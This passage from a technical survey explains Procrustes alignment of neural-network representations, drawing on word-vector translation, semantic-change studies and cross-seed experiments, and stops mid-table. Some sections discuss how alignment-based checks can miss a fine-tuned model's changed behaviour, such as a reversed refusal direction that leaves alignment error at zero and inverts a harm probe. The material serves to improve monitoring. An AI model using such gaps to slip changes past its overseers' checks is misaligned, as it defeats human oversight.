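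Contrastive training can determine representations up to a rotation. It gives related inputs, such as two crops of the same photograph, similar vectors and pushes the vectors of unrelated inputs apart. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, suppose that a few hidden factors, such as an object's position and colour, generate each input. Their theorem makes the following assumptions:

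- The factors z are spread evenly over a unit sphere, and different factors always produce different inputs.
- Given one input's factors z, a related input has factors z̃ with a probability proportional to exp(κ z·z̃), where κ is a constant.
- The network is flexible enough to match this distribution, and it minimises the loss with an unlimited supply of unrelated examples.

The loss is then lowest when the dot products of the representations are proportional to those of the factors, and only a rotation with a common scale factor achieves this. Two networks that each recover the factors up to a rotation therefore differ from each other by a rotation. The same network produces both vectors in each dot product, unlike in next-token prediction, so nothing can compensate for a stretch. Real data will not satisfy these assumptions exactly. When Zimmermann and colleagues violated them severely,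 the representations were still roughly linearly related to the true factors, but a linear relation allows stretching. The theorem of Roeder and colleagues needs no such assumptions about hidden factors because, as *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) points out, it only relates two learned representations to each other.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves a similar theorem for joint-embedding predictive architectures. These networks learn to give two views of a scene similar vectors, while a second term in the loss stops all vectors from becoming equal. Separately trained networks agree up to a rotation if their training pairs link the same states of the world equally often and the best solution is unique up to a rotation. The paper proves this uniqueness for k-dimensional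 representations with zero mean and equal variance in all directions. The proof requires a gap between the k-th and the next eigenvalue of a matrix that records how often training pairs link any two states.

Requiring that gap rules out some cases. If both members of every pair show the same state, the matrix is the identity, so all its eigenvalues are 1 and there is no gap. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) criticises the proof over such pairs. Balestriero and LeCun also bound the error for networks trained on different pairs, and in 300 simulated worlds the actual error was at most 18% of the bound. They regard next-token prediction as an unfavourable case because it pairs the beginning of a document with its continuation, which shares its writing style as well as its subject.

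In recommender models, a small change in the loss can determine whether equally good solutions differ only by a rotation. Such a model learns one vector per user and one per film, and predicts a preference from their dot product. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, analyse a linear version. Penalising large user vectors and large film vectors separately makes the solution unique up to a rotation. If the penalty applies only to their product, any coordinate can grow in the user vectors and shrink in the film vectors without changing the loss. In one extreme case, every film has a cosine similarity of zero to all other films. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) proves that restricting all vectors to length 1 prevents this rescaling.

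In the film recommender of Maystre and colleagues, tuning set the penalty to zero, so the loss allowed versions to differ by any invertible linear map. A rotation still aligned them well, probably because the training procedure kept their scales similar.

Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, show how training can make representations match up to a rotation in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix after another. Almost all solutions with the lowest loss have representations that no rotation can match. However, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small random batches of data, acts as if the loss also penalised large gradients. Among the solutions with the lowest loss, those that minimise this penalty all have the same representations up to a rotation and a scale factor. The result fails with weight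 decay, a common penalty on large weights, and with infinitely small training steps, because the solution then depends on the initialisation. It supports using rotations to align retrained networks, but does not guarantee that they will work for a large language model.

### Symmetries of the architecture and the optimiser

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, prove that normalisation in a transformer's residual stream restricts linear changes of coordinates to a rotation multiplied by a single number. If a change stretched some directions more than others, the length RMSNorm divides by would change by a different factor for each input, and no fixed adjustment of the next weights could correct that. Other parts of a transformer have different symmetries.

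| Part of the network | Changes that the weights can compensate for |
|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, scale factors folded into the weights | rotations and one common scale factor |
| Residual stream without normalisation | any invertible linear map |
| Queries and keys, the vectors that an attention head compares, if it takes their dot products directly | any invertible linear map of the queries, with the opposite change to the keys |
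| Neurons behind a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero | reordering, and a positive scale factor for each neuron |

Procrustes alignment therefore suits the residual stream best. A rotation may be too strict for queries and keys. It is too permissive for activations after an elementwise nonlinearity, because it can mix neurons that the network's function keeps separate. Reordering neurons is a kind of rotation, so the method can still find the right match, but it may also find a closer one that has no meaning for the network.

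These symmetries don't explain why two separately trained models should differ by a rotation. Murphy and Brostow stress that normalisation fixes the angles within each model but does not make them equal across models. When they replaced LayerNorm in a small vision transformer with an elementwise function, a rotation performed as well as before relative to the best linear map. They conjecture that models learn the same relations among concepts because they learn from the same world, but they don't test this.

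The optimiser affects which of the equivalent networks training produces. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* describes rotating a network's parameters, training it, and then undoing the rotation. Stochastic gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, because its updates follow the gradient, which rotates with the coordinates. Adam gives a different model because it scales each coordinate separately, and this scaling does not rotate with them. Elhage and colleagues ruled out layer normalisation and limited numerical precision as causes of the favoured axes in transformers. Procrustes can still align models with favoured axes, since it can find a rotation in any orientation. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* found rotations between small models that looked random, although favoured axes could in principle bring independently trained models closer to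 a shared frame.

### When the rotation is itself the change

Suppose a new version reverses the sign of every representation, so that Y = −X. The best rotation is Q = −I, and the alignment error is exactly zero. But a probe that flags a request as harmful when w·x is positive would compute −w·x on the new version if the representations were not converted first, so it would flag exactly the requests it used to pass. The model's next layer has the same problem if its weights have not changed.

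Between independently trained networks, such a reversal is only a different choice of coordinates, and converting the probe makes it work again. But a fine-tuned model starts with its predecessor's later layers. If fine-tuning rotates one layer's output and leaves the later layers unchanged, those layers receive different inputs, and the model may behave differently. Alignment removes this rotation before the error is measured, so the error does not include it.

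A comparison of a model with its fine-tuned copy should therefore also report how far the fitted rotation Q is from the identity matrix. The squared distance is ‖Q − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(Q). The distance is zero if nothing has rotated and at most 2√d, for a complete reversal. A random rotation has a trace close to zero, so its distance is about √(2d). At d = 4,096, the maximum is 128 and a random rotation gives about 90.5, and a fine-tuned copy should be far below both.

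Even this number can stay small when one important direction changes. Suppose fine-tuning reverses a unit vector u and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Then Q = I − 2uuᵀ, and its distance from the identity is only 2 out of a possible 128. The alignment error is still zero, but a probe that reads u gives the opposite answer on every input. If the later layers use u to decide whether to refuse, the model could start answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A probe for that property would reveal the reversal, because its weights w and their converted form Qᵀw would point in opposite directions, but someone would need to have the probe already. Cao and colleagues' probes worked on fine-tuned copies without conversion, so such a reversal cannot explain the weaker refusals in those copies.

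With few anchors, the arbitrary part of the fitted rotation can also make Q look far from the identity when nothing has turned. It is safer to report the error twice, without any rotation and with the best one. The difference between the two squared errors is

‖X − Y‖² − ‖XQ − Y‖² = 2(s₁ + s₂ + … − tr(XᵀY)),

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values of XᵀY. It depends only on the anchors and not on how the software fills in the rest of Q. In the earlier example with four anchors, the squared error was 26 without a rotation and 2 with it. For two independently trained networks, the 24 that the rotation removed would be irrelevant. For a fine-tuned copy, they would be most of the change.

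If fine-tuning has produced a large rotation, a low alignment error is no longer good evidence that the model's behaviour is unchanged. The rotation does not prove that behaviour has changed either, because fine-tuning may have adjusted the later layers to match.

### Large errors that barely affect the output

The alignment error can also be large when the output stays the same. A classifier with ten classes and a 512-dimensional final layer uses at most nine directions of that layer to calculate its probabilities, because only the differences between its ten weight vectors matter. The representations could change by any amount in the other 503 directions without affecting the predictions.

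A language model usually has more tokens in its vocabulary than coordinates in its final layer, so changing that layer's output in any direction changes at least some of the logits, the scores that the model turns into probabilities. But even a large change may have little effect on the probabilities when the model is confident. If the top token's logit is 10 higher than that of its only serious rival, its probability is about 0.99995, and doubling the lead to 20 raises that probability by less than 0.0001.

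Nielsen and colleagues use this effect to prove that nearly equal outputs do not guarantee similar representations. They start with a model whose representations form one cluster per label, and build a second model with the clusters arranged differently. Each cluster keeps its position relative to its own label's output vector, but has different neighbours. As the output vectors grow longer, both models assign the same label a probability closer to 1 for each input, and the difference between their probabilities shrinks towards zero. The representations do not change, and no linear map, including a rotation, matches one model's to the other's.

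The same problem occurs in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues found CIFAR-10 image classifiers that performed similarly well but had substantially different representations, apparently for the same reason. In their experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, so the problem may be milder in large models.

One could reduce such false alarms by weighting the remaining differences by their effect on the output. At the final layer, this means multiplying XQ − Y by the new version's output matrix. For earlier layers, Murphy and Brostow use the Jacobian lens, which estimates the direction that most increases the model's tendency to produce a given word. The part of the alignment error that lies along these directions should matter most. However, the lens averages the effect of small changes over many texts, so it could miss a change that affects the output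 only in rare contexts.

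## Evidence from word vectors: translation between languages and change of meaning over time

Researchers aligned word vectors long before they aligned versions of large language models. A word-vector model stores one vector for each word in its vocabulary, so the words serve as anchors, and there is no layer or token position to choose. Alignment helps translate words if the vectors of two languages match closely. It also helps trace changes of meaning by showing which words fail to match between two periods, and this use is the closest precedent for finding unintended changes between model versions.

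### A linear map between languages

The skip-gram version of Google's word2vec program learns word vectors by adjusting them so that each word predicts its neighbours in a text. Every word has two vectors, one for predicting and one for being predicted. The probability of a neighbour grows with the dot product of the word's first vector and the neighbour's second vector. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "school" and "university", therefore end up close together.

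Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, noticed that the vectors for English number and animal words formed much the same pattern as those for their Spanish counterparts. They translated the 5,000 most frequent English words with Google Translate and fitted the matrix W that minimises the sum of ‖Wx − z‖², where x is an English word's vector and z is its translation's vector. They then mapped the next 1,000 English words with W and checked whether the closest Spanish vector belonged to the correct translation.

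The map gave the expected Spanish translation for 33% of the English words. The Spanish vocabulary had about 107,000 entries, so random guessing would have scored almost zero. Comparing spellings scored 13%, and comparing raw counts of neighbouring words scored 19%. From English to Czech, the map scored 27%. The test was strict, because it counted a synonym of the expected translation as an error.

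Training the vectors on more text (several billion words) raised English-to-Spanish accuracy to 53%. The paper's abstract reports almost 90%, but that figure covers only the half or so of the words on which the method was most confident, and a word counts as correct if its translation is among the five closest vectors.

### From a linear map to a rotation

Xing, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Normalized Word Embedding and Orthogonal Transform for Bilingual Word Translation*, found that this procedure compares vectors inconsistently. Word2vec trains on dot products, but Mikolov and colleagues fitted the map with squared distances and looked up translations by cosine. Xing and colleagues fixed this by keeping every vector at length 1 during training and restricting the map to a rotation, which preserves that length.

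Smith, Turban and colleagues (2017) gave another argument for a rotation in *Offline bilingual word vectors, orthogonal transformations and the inverted softmax*. Suppose W maps English vectors to Italian ones and Q maps them back. If two words are to have the same similarity score in both directions, Q must equal Wᵀ. A vector mapped to Italian and back should also return to where it started, so WᵀW = I, which makes W a rotation. Smith and colleagues compare the two languages to maps of England drawn by two cartographers without a compass, where both maps are correct but one is turned by an unknown angle.

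This argument describes what a consistent map should look like, but it doesn't prove that real languages differ by a rotation. Word2vec's loss doesn't require a rotation either, because one set of vectors can stretch if the other shrinks to compensate, as in the recommender models discussed earlier. We therefore need experiments to find out whether a rotation is good enough. In the following table, accuracy is the share of test words whose closest vector in the other language is a correct translation.

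| Study and language pair | Coordinates per vector | Linear map | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xing and colleagues, English to Spanish | 300 | 30.4% | 39.0% |
| Xing and colleagues, English to Spanish | 500 | 25.8% | 39.9% |
| Xing and colleagues, English to Spanish | 700 | 20.7% | 41.0% |
| Smith and colleagues, English to Italian | same for both maps | 33.8% | 36.9% |
| Smith and colleagues, Italian to English | same for both maps | 24.9% | 32.2% |

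The rotation did better than the linear map every time. In the experiments of Xing and colleagues, the linear map got worse as the vectors got wider, but the rotation did not. The linear map probably overfitted, since with 700 coordinates it has 490,000 free entries, and each fit used about 5,400 word pairs. Xing and colleagues also changed the lengths of the vectors, so the rotation may explain only part of their larger gains.

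Accuracy also depends on the method used to search for the translation. In spaces with many dimensions, some vectors become "hubs" that are the nearest neighbour of many others, so the search can wrongly pick them as translations. Smith and colleagues raised accuracy from English to Italian from 36.9% to 43.1% by correcting for hubs and dropping the weakest directions, without fitting a new rotation. Word frequency mattered even more. They correctly translated 69% of test words among the 5,000 most common, but only 20% among those ranked between 100,000 and 200,000.

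Smith and colleagues' experiment with poor anchors is particularly relevant to model versions. They replaced the dictionary with the 47,074 strings that appeared in both vocabularies, such as "London" and "DNA". Some of these pairs must have been wrong, because words with the same spelling can have different meanings. The linear map's accuracy fell to 1.0%, while the rotation still reached 39.9%. This comparison overstates the rotation's advantage, since only the rotation used the improved search. But canonical correlation analysis, which equalises the variance in all directions and then rotates, reached 29.1% with the plain search, so a rotation evidently tolerates many bad anchors.

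### Alignment without a dictionary

*Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) introduced MUSE, a program that aligns two languages without known word pairs. MUSE first trains a small network to distinguish mapped English vectors from, say, Italian ones, while adjusting the map to make them indistinguishable. An extra step after each update keeps the map close to a rotation. Once the languages are roughly aligned, MUSE finds pairs of words that are each other's nearest neighbours across the two languages and uses them as anchors for ordinary Procrustes alignment. It favours frequent words because rare ones have less reliable vectors.

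On a standard English–Italian test, MUSE found the correct translation for 66.2% of words, compared with 63.7% for the best method that used a dictionary. Smith and colleagues had reached 43%, but with vectors trained on different text, so the increase doesn't measure the benefit of the new method.

MUSE remains one of the usual benchmarks for new methods, according to *A survey of neural-network-based methods utilising comparable data for finding translation equivalents* (2024). The survey also reports criticism of the dictionaries published with MUSE, which contain wrong translations because a program compiled them. Small differences between methods' scores on these dictionaries are therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

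### Distant languages and mismatched training

Conneau and colleagues worked mostly with major languages such as Spanish, French, Russian and Chinese. In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) ran the same program on other languages. For comparison, they also fitted a Procrustes rotation using words spelled the same in both languages as anchors. The last column of the table measures how differently the two languages arrange small groups of neighbouring words, where 0 means no difference by this measure.

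| Language pair | No dictionary | Identical spellings as anchors | Difference in structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Spanish | 81.9% | 82.6% | 2.07 |
| English–Polish | 46.8% | 52.6% | 2.56 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7% | 39.2% | 3.14 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1% | 46.6% | 3.27 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6% | 24.4% | 3.98 |
| English–Greek | 0.07% | 43.0% | 5.01 |
| English–Estonian | 0.00% | 31.5% | 6.61 |
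| English–Finnish | 0.09% | 28.0% | 7.33 |

For Greek, Estonian and Finnish, the method without a dictionary translated fewer than one word in a thousand correctly. Replacing the 12 million words of the Finnish Wikipedia with a collection of 1.7 billion words left the accuracy at zero, so too little text was not the reason, at least for Finnish.

A usable rotation existed, so most of this failure came from the search for it. Identically spelled words were enough to find it, and about one in ten runs with a different random seed did as well as the Turkish one. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) reached a similar diagnosis for pairs such as English and Japanese, where the first rough alignment was too poor for the later steps to improve.

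Even with anchors, accuracy was only 28% to 43% for Finnish, Estonian and Greek, about half the Spanish figure or less. A rotation probably fits these languages less well. But the test was also harder for Finnish and Estonian, which have ten or more grammatical cases, because it counted only one of a word's many forms as correct. Greek uses a different alphabet, so its identically spelled anchors include fewer real translations.

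Mismatch also has causes other than language. Søgaard and colleagues found much lower accuracy without a dictionary when the two sets of vectors came from different kinds of text, such as parliamentary debates and medical documents, or from different training algorithms. *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (2020) examines poor training of the vectors as a further cause. Earlier results from Mikolov and colleagues also point to this cause. For English words ranked between 15,000 and 19,000 in frequency, the correct Spanish translation was among the five closest vectors about 60% of the time when the vectors were trained on large collections of text, but only 25% of the time when the collections were small.

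Two versions of a model usually differ less than Finnish and English do, and *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?* (2018) tests a case much closer to retraining. It trained vectors on two separate tenths of the English Wikipedia with the same algorithm and aligned them perfectly without known pairs. When the algorithms differed, alignment without known pairs failed even on identical text, but a linear map fitted with known pairs still matched the words perfectly. Developers comparing model versions always have known pairs, because they can run the same inputs through both.

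A word counts as matched in this test if its counterpart is closer than any other word, so a perfect score is possible even when the two vectors are some distance apart. This remaining distance is harmless for translation, but historians of language use it to measure how much a word's meaning has changed.

### Tracking words across decades

Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, trained separate word vectors for each decade in six collections of English, French, German and Chinese texts, most of which went back to about 1800. They aligned each decade's vectors to the next decade's with a Procrustes rotation, using the whole vocabulary as anchors. They then measured how much a word's meaning had changed by the cosine distance between its aligned vectors.

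They tested the vectors in two ways. First, they checked whether the right pairs of words had moved together or apart in 28 known shifts. "Gay", for example, should have moved away from "happy" and towards "lesbian". On the largest English collection, word2vec vectors moved in the right direction every time, and 89% of the shifts were statistically significant. This result doesn't test the alignment, because it relies on cosines between words of the same decade, which a rotation leaves unchanged.

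In a better test of alignment, Hamilton and colleagues ranked the words of English fiction by their distance between the 1900s and the 1990s and examined the top ten. They judged seven of the ten to be genuine changes when they used word2vec, but only four when they used vectors from a singular value decomposition of word counts. One of the seven was "wanting", which had gone from "lacking" to "wishing for". The false discoveries included "romance", which had moved because some of the scanned books had advertisements on their covers. Hamilton and colleagues used the fiction collection because scientific terms dominated the list from the collection of all genres, and they did so because the mix of books had changed.

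These results are encouraging because the method was applied without specifying which changes to look for. But seven out of ten comes from a small sample, the researchers judged the results themselves, and a list of the largest movements doesn't show how many real changes the method missed. Similar false discoveries can occur when comparing model versions, because a change in the mix of training data can move a representation even if nothing important about the model's behaviour has changed.

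Hamilton and colleagues then proposed a law of conformity, under which frequent words change more slowly, and a law of innovation, under which words with many meanings change faster than others of the same frequency. Both laws depended on the small distances of thousands of ordinary words, and nobody knew how much those words had actually changed.

### When the anchors themselves change

Using the whole vocabulary as anchors includes the words whose change we want to measure. This works if most words keep their meaning, because those words then determine the rotation, and the changed words are the ones it fits poorly. *Compass-aligned Distributional Embeddings for Studying Semantic Differences across Corpora* (2020) treats anchors as points that should not move, and notes that choosing them requires knowledge of the domain.

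A simple calculation shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose the anchors are equally long and spread evenly around a plane. A share p of them turns by an angle θ, while the others stay where they are. The best rotation then turns by an angle φ, where

tan φ = p sin θ / (1 − p + p cos θ).

If a tenth of the anchors turn by 90 degrees, the fitted rotation φ is about 6 degrees. After alignment, the changed anchors are off by 84 degrees and the stable ones by 6, so they are still easy to tell apart. If half of them turn, every anchor is off by 45 degrees and the two groups look the same. If 60% turn, the stable anchors are off by 56 degrees and the changed ones by only 34, so the stable words appear to have changed more than the words that did change.

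This happens because all the changed anchors rotate in the same way. If each one moves in its own direction, their effects on the fitted rotation largely cancel, which may be why the many false pairs in Smith and colleagues' experiment affected the result so little. Most changes in word meaning are probably scattered in this way. Fine-tuning is more likely to change the representations of many inputs together, for example by giving all of a model's answers a new tone. Centring removes a shift that all the representations share, but it doesn't remove a shared rotation.

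One safeguard is to refit the rotation without the anchors that have the largest errors and see whether the ranking changes. This helps only if most of the original anchors were unchanged.

### Apparent change in unchanged text

Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017), in *Outta Control*, asked how much change the method would find where there was none. They sampled 10 million five-word sequences per year from English fiction published between 1900 and 1999, grouped them by decade, reduced the word counts to 300 coordinates and aligned the decades by Procrustes, as Hamilton and colleagues had done. They then repeated the analysis on two control collections:

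- In the first, they shuffled the sequences across the decades, so that every "decade" contained text from the whole century in equal parts.
- In the second, they drew 30 random samples of 10 million sequences, all from 1999.

No word could have changed its meaning between the parts of either collection, yet the average distance in the shuffled text was well above zero in every decade. The distance was greater in the real historical text, so some of the change measured there was genuine, but much of it was noise.

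The law of conformity fared worse, because the correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was almost the same in the real history (−0.748) as in the shuffled text (−0.747). Frequency explained 67% of the variation in apparent change in the real history and 56% in the shuffled text, so at most the difference of 11 percentage points could reflect a law of language. Adding the number of meanings to the analysis raised these figures only to 68% and 60%. Dubossarsky and colleagues also re-examined a law that Dubossarsky had helped to propose, that typical members of a category change less. This effect also shrank greatly, though a small one remained.

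A short proof explains why unchanged words appear to move. Let x and y be vectors of length 1 for the same word, estimated from two independent samples of the same text. Their squared distance is |x − y|² = 2 − 2x·y, which is twice their cosine distance. If the two vectors differ only through random variation, the expected squared distance is also twice the sum of the variances of the coordinates. The expected cosine distance is therefore

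E[1 − x·y] = Var(x₁) + Var(x₂) + … + Var(x_d).

The result is zero only if there is no noise. With 300 coordinates that each vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, it is 300 × 0.0004 = 0.12. Procrustes alignment cannot remove this distance, because it applies the same rotation to every word and the noise differs from word to word.

Rare words have noisier vectors because they are based on fewer examples, so they seem to change faster. Dubossarsky and colleagues found that the strength of this effect depended greatly on how the vectors were built. In the samples from 1999, the correlation between frequency and apparent change was −0.295 before they reduced the word counts to 300 coordinates and −0.793 afterwards, because the reduction distorted rare words more. Hamilton and colleagues had expected this problem with reduced word counts, so they based their laws on word2vec vectors instead.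 They started the training for each decade from the previous decade's vectors, much as fine-tuning starts from an existing model. But Dubossarsky and colleagues report similar results for word2vec in their own controls.

The random seed adds further noise. Word2vec starts with random vectors and draws random examples during training, so two runs on identical text give different results even after alignment. *Word Embeddings* (2020) reduces this instability by averaging a word's vectors over several aligned samples. Averaging ten runs with independent noise cuts the noise variance to a tenth and, by the formula above, does the same to the spurious distance. Averaging runs on the same text does not remove the noise that comes from having a limited amount of text.

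With this averaging, *Word Embeddings* finds a clear difference between the real history and the shuffled control, and disputes the conclusion that frequency has a small effect. An earlier survey, *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018), called the question of the laws open. The objection to the original evidence still holds, because the reply itself depends on a comparison with the shuffled text.

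### The Global Anchor Method

Yin, Sachidananda and Prabhakar (2018), in *The Global Anchor Method for Quantifying Linguistic Shifts and Domain Adaptation*, compared two collections of text without fitting a rotation. Earlier studies had taken a word's dot products with a few hand-picked anchor words and checked whether they differed between two periods. Yin and colleagues used every word in the shared vocabulary as an anchor. If E and F are the matrices of word vectors for the two collections, with one row per word, their measure is

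‖EEᵀ − FFᵀ‖.

This is the difference between the two tables of dot products, which also appears in Maystre and colleagues' bound on the alignment error. Yin and colleagues prove a tighter relation under the extra assumption that the columns of each matrix are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. This is roughly true if the word vectors spread equally in all directions.

Under this assumption, the singular values of EᵀF are the cosines of d angles, θ₁ to θ_d, and the two measures take a simple form:

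- The squared alignment error is 2d − 2(cos θ₁ + … + cos θ_d), which equals the sum of the terms 4 sin²(θ/2).
- The squared global anchor distance is 2d − 2(cos² θ₁ + … + cos² θ_d), which equals the sum of the terms 2 sin² θ.

For each angle, the anchor term is 2 cos²(θ/2) times the alignment term. This factor lies between 1 and 2 for angles up to 90 degrees, so

‖E − FQ‖ ≤ ‖EEᵀ − FFᵀ‖ ≤ √2 ‖E − FQ‖.

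The alignment error divided by the anchor distance should therefore lie between 0.707 and 1. Yin and colleagues checked this with vectors for each year from 1900 to 2000. Across about 10,000 pairs of years, the ratio averaged 0.826 and stayed between 0.774 and 0.855. So for word vectors, the two methods give almost the same information about how much two collections differ overall.

The result does not carry over directly to language models. The assumption of equal spread fails badly in the middle layers of transformers because of the outlier directions that Gabriel and colleagues found there, so only the looser bound of Maystre and colleagues still applies.

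Like CKA, the Global Anchor Method does not fit a map between the two spaces, so it can compare representations of different widths but cannot convert a probe from one model for use on the other. It also has the problem of changed anchors, because each word's score depends on all the other words.

Yin and colleagues used it to compare whole years of English fiction. The distance generally grew with the time between two collections, but the language of 1944 was unusually close to that of 1915 to 1918, presumably because writers in both periods wrote a great deal about war. Wartime texts do differ from those of other years, but mostly in subject matter, and a single number for a whole collection cannot separate that difference from a change in what words mean.

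### One model for all periods

*Computational modeling of semantic change* (2023) describes how the field moved from storing one vector per word to using models that represent each occurrence or each sense of a word separately. A pretrained language model gives "cell" one vector in a sentence about prisons and another in a sentence about biology. A researcher can run old and new texts through the same model and compare the vectors it produces for a word in each.

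*Can Word Sense Distribution Detect Semantic Changes of Words?* (2023) measures change in a word's meaning by comparing the mix of its senses in two periods. It compares this method with earlier ones on SemEval 2020 Task 1, a shared benchmark for detecting changes of meaning. *A Semantic Distance Metric Learning approach for Lexical Semantic Change Detection* (2024) trains an encoder to distinguish word senses and learns a distance for comparing the two periods.

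Because a single model processes the text from both periods, all the vectors share a coordinate system and need no rotation. Developers who compare two versions of a model must run the same text through both, so they still need either a rotation or a measure that doesn't depend on the coordinate system. The older work on word vectors therefore remains the more useful guide for them.

### A no-change baseline for model versions

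The controls of Dubossarsky and colleagues show that an alignment error is hard to interpret without knowing how large it would be if nothing relevant had changed. For a retrained model, the natural baseline is the error between two versions trained on the same data with different seeds. For a fine-tuned model, it is the error between the original and several copies that were fine-tuned on comparable harmless data and still behave like the original. The controls should use the same amount of data and number of training steps as the version being tested, since either could affect the error.

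An average baseline is not enough to identify which inputs have changed. In the shuffled text, the vectors of rare words moved more than those of common words, and in language models the representations of unusual prompts may well move more too. A test should therefore compare each anchor's error with that anchor's own errors in the control runs, or with those of similar anchors.

This takes many control runs. Suppose a developer has 20 and flags every anchor whose error in the new version is higher than in all 20. If nothing has changed, the new error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 21, so each anchor has a 1 in 21 chance of a false alarm. With 10,000 anchors, that gives about 476 false alarms. Pooling anchors of the same kind, such as all medical questions, reduces the number of comparisons and averages out some of the noise.

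Linguists also create artificial changes of known size to find out how many real changes the method would miss, since control runs without change cannot show this. They take texts in which every occurrence of a word is labeled with its sense, and split them so that one sense is more common in one half. A developer could similarly fine-tune a copy of a model to weaken its refusals slightly, and check whether the errors on the relevant prompts rise above the baseline.

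## Experiments on networks trained from different initialisations

A deep network's behaviour depends on all of its many layers, so results from word vectors may not carry over. *Convergent Learning* (2015) was an early test of whether deep networks learn the same representations from different random initial weights. It looked for a reordering of one network's units that would pair each with a similar unit in another network. According to Murphy and Brostow's summary, individual neurons rarely matched one to one, but groups of neurons spanned the same subspaces. Aligning the networks therefore requires a more flexible transformation than a reordering, and a rotation is the obvious candidate.

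In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues compared networks of the same architecture layer by layer. For a given layer in one network, the most similar layer in the other was usually the one at the same position. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, found the same correspondence with Procrustes scores. An engineer who retrains a model can therefore reasonably compare layer 12 of the old model with layer 12 of the new one.

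### How much a rotation loses and gains

Kapoor and colleagues trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, using four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They fitted three maps between corresponding layers: a reordering of the neurons, a rotation and an unconstrained linear map. They scored each map by the correlation between mapped and actual activations on held-out images. The unconstrained map always scored highest, modestly ahead of the rotation, and the reordering always scored lowest. The rotation also came close to the unconstrained map in a vision transformer and in a network trained with a contrastive loss.

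Nelson and colleagues fitted the same three kinds of map between independently trained networks, but added a scale factor to the rotation. They give exact figures, including some for a language model. The table shows the average distance that remained after mapping, as a fraction of the diameter of the representation space.

| Pair of networks | Reordering | Rotation and scale | Free linear map |
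|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, two seeds | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| ResNet-18 image classifier, two seeds | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |
| Masked autoencoders, first pair | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| Masked autoencoders, second pair | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |

For Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, the rotation closes 78% of the gap between the reordering and the free map. For ResNet-18 it closes 85%. For the two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, it closes only 55% and 67%, and the free map's error is less than half the rotation's. Nelson and colleagues measured these errors on the same inputs they used for fitting, which favours the free map because it can overfit the most. The difference for the autoencoders is still large, so these results only weakly support their theorem, which predicts an approximate rotation for this type of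 model.

Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether individual neurons match. They randomly rotated one network's activations and searched again for the best reordering. In the ImageNet classifiers, this lowered the score in every layer, in one case to about a third. (The paper reports this as a 202% difference, which makes sense only relative to the lower score.) In vision transformers, the rotation made no difference. This fits the symmetries described earlier, because a convolutional network applies its nonlinearity to each channel separately. Procrustes alignment therefore ignores a real correspondence between neurons in convolutional networks.

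The reordering scores warrant some caution because they still ranged from 0.14 to 0.83 after the random rotation. Neurons can evidently correlate well without matching, presumably because a few strong patterns affect many channels at once.

### Most of the match appears early in training

Kapoor and colleagues also tracked the Procrustes score through the first ten passes over the training data. Nearly all the eventual agreement between seeds was present after the first pass, long before accuracy peaked. They got the same result when they compared partly trained networks with fully trained ones. The first layers matched well even without training, because an untrained early layer is already close to a linear function of the image. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that most of the match comes from the images and the architecture, and little from the final solution to the task.

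This is a problem for anyone who wants to use alignment to check behaviour. If a network aligns with a fully trained one almost as well after one pass through the training data as it ever will, a good score is little evidence that the two perform equally well. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their scores may miss subtle changes that matter for the task.

The match also depended on the images. Kapoor and colleagues repeated the comparison on 17 altered image collections, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with false colours. Early layers matched about as well as on ordinary photographs, but later layers diverged, most of all on the collections where the classifiers made the most mistakes. Unusual anchors may therefore reveal differences that don't show up with ordinary ones. But they also raise the error between two networks that were trained from different seeds and both work as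 intended, so a no-change baseline has to use the same anchors.

### Moving a sparse autoencoder between seeds

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, the independent researcher Jordan McCann tested whether an interpretability tool still works after a rotation. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one network's residual stream and applied it to the activations of a network trained from another seed, using the same inputs. McCann scored the reconstructions by explained variance (EV), which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean.

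The first experiment used a toy transformer with two layers, 64 coordinates and 104,448 parameters. It takes strings made up of three kinds of brackets. At each position it outputs the current bracket, how many brackets are still open, and whether the string has been valid so far. McCann trained two groups of five networks. In one group, four networks used the first network's trained input and output weights, which stayed frozen. In the other, all five started independently.

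The second experiment used nine public training runs of Pythia-70m, which has six layers and 512 coordinates. McCann compared eight of the runs with the remaining one at seven places in the residual stream.

| Measure | Toy, shared input and output weights | Toy, independent | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|---|
| EV without rotation | negative at every internal site | −1.53 to −0.58 | −2.11 to 0.75 |
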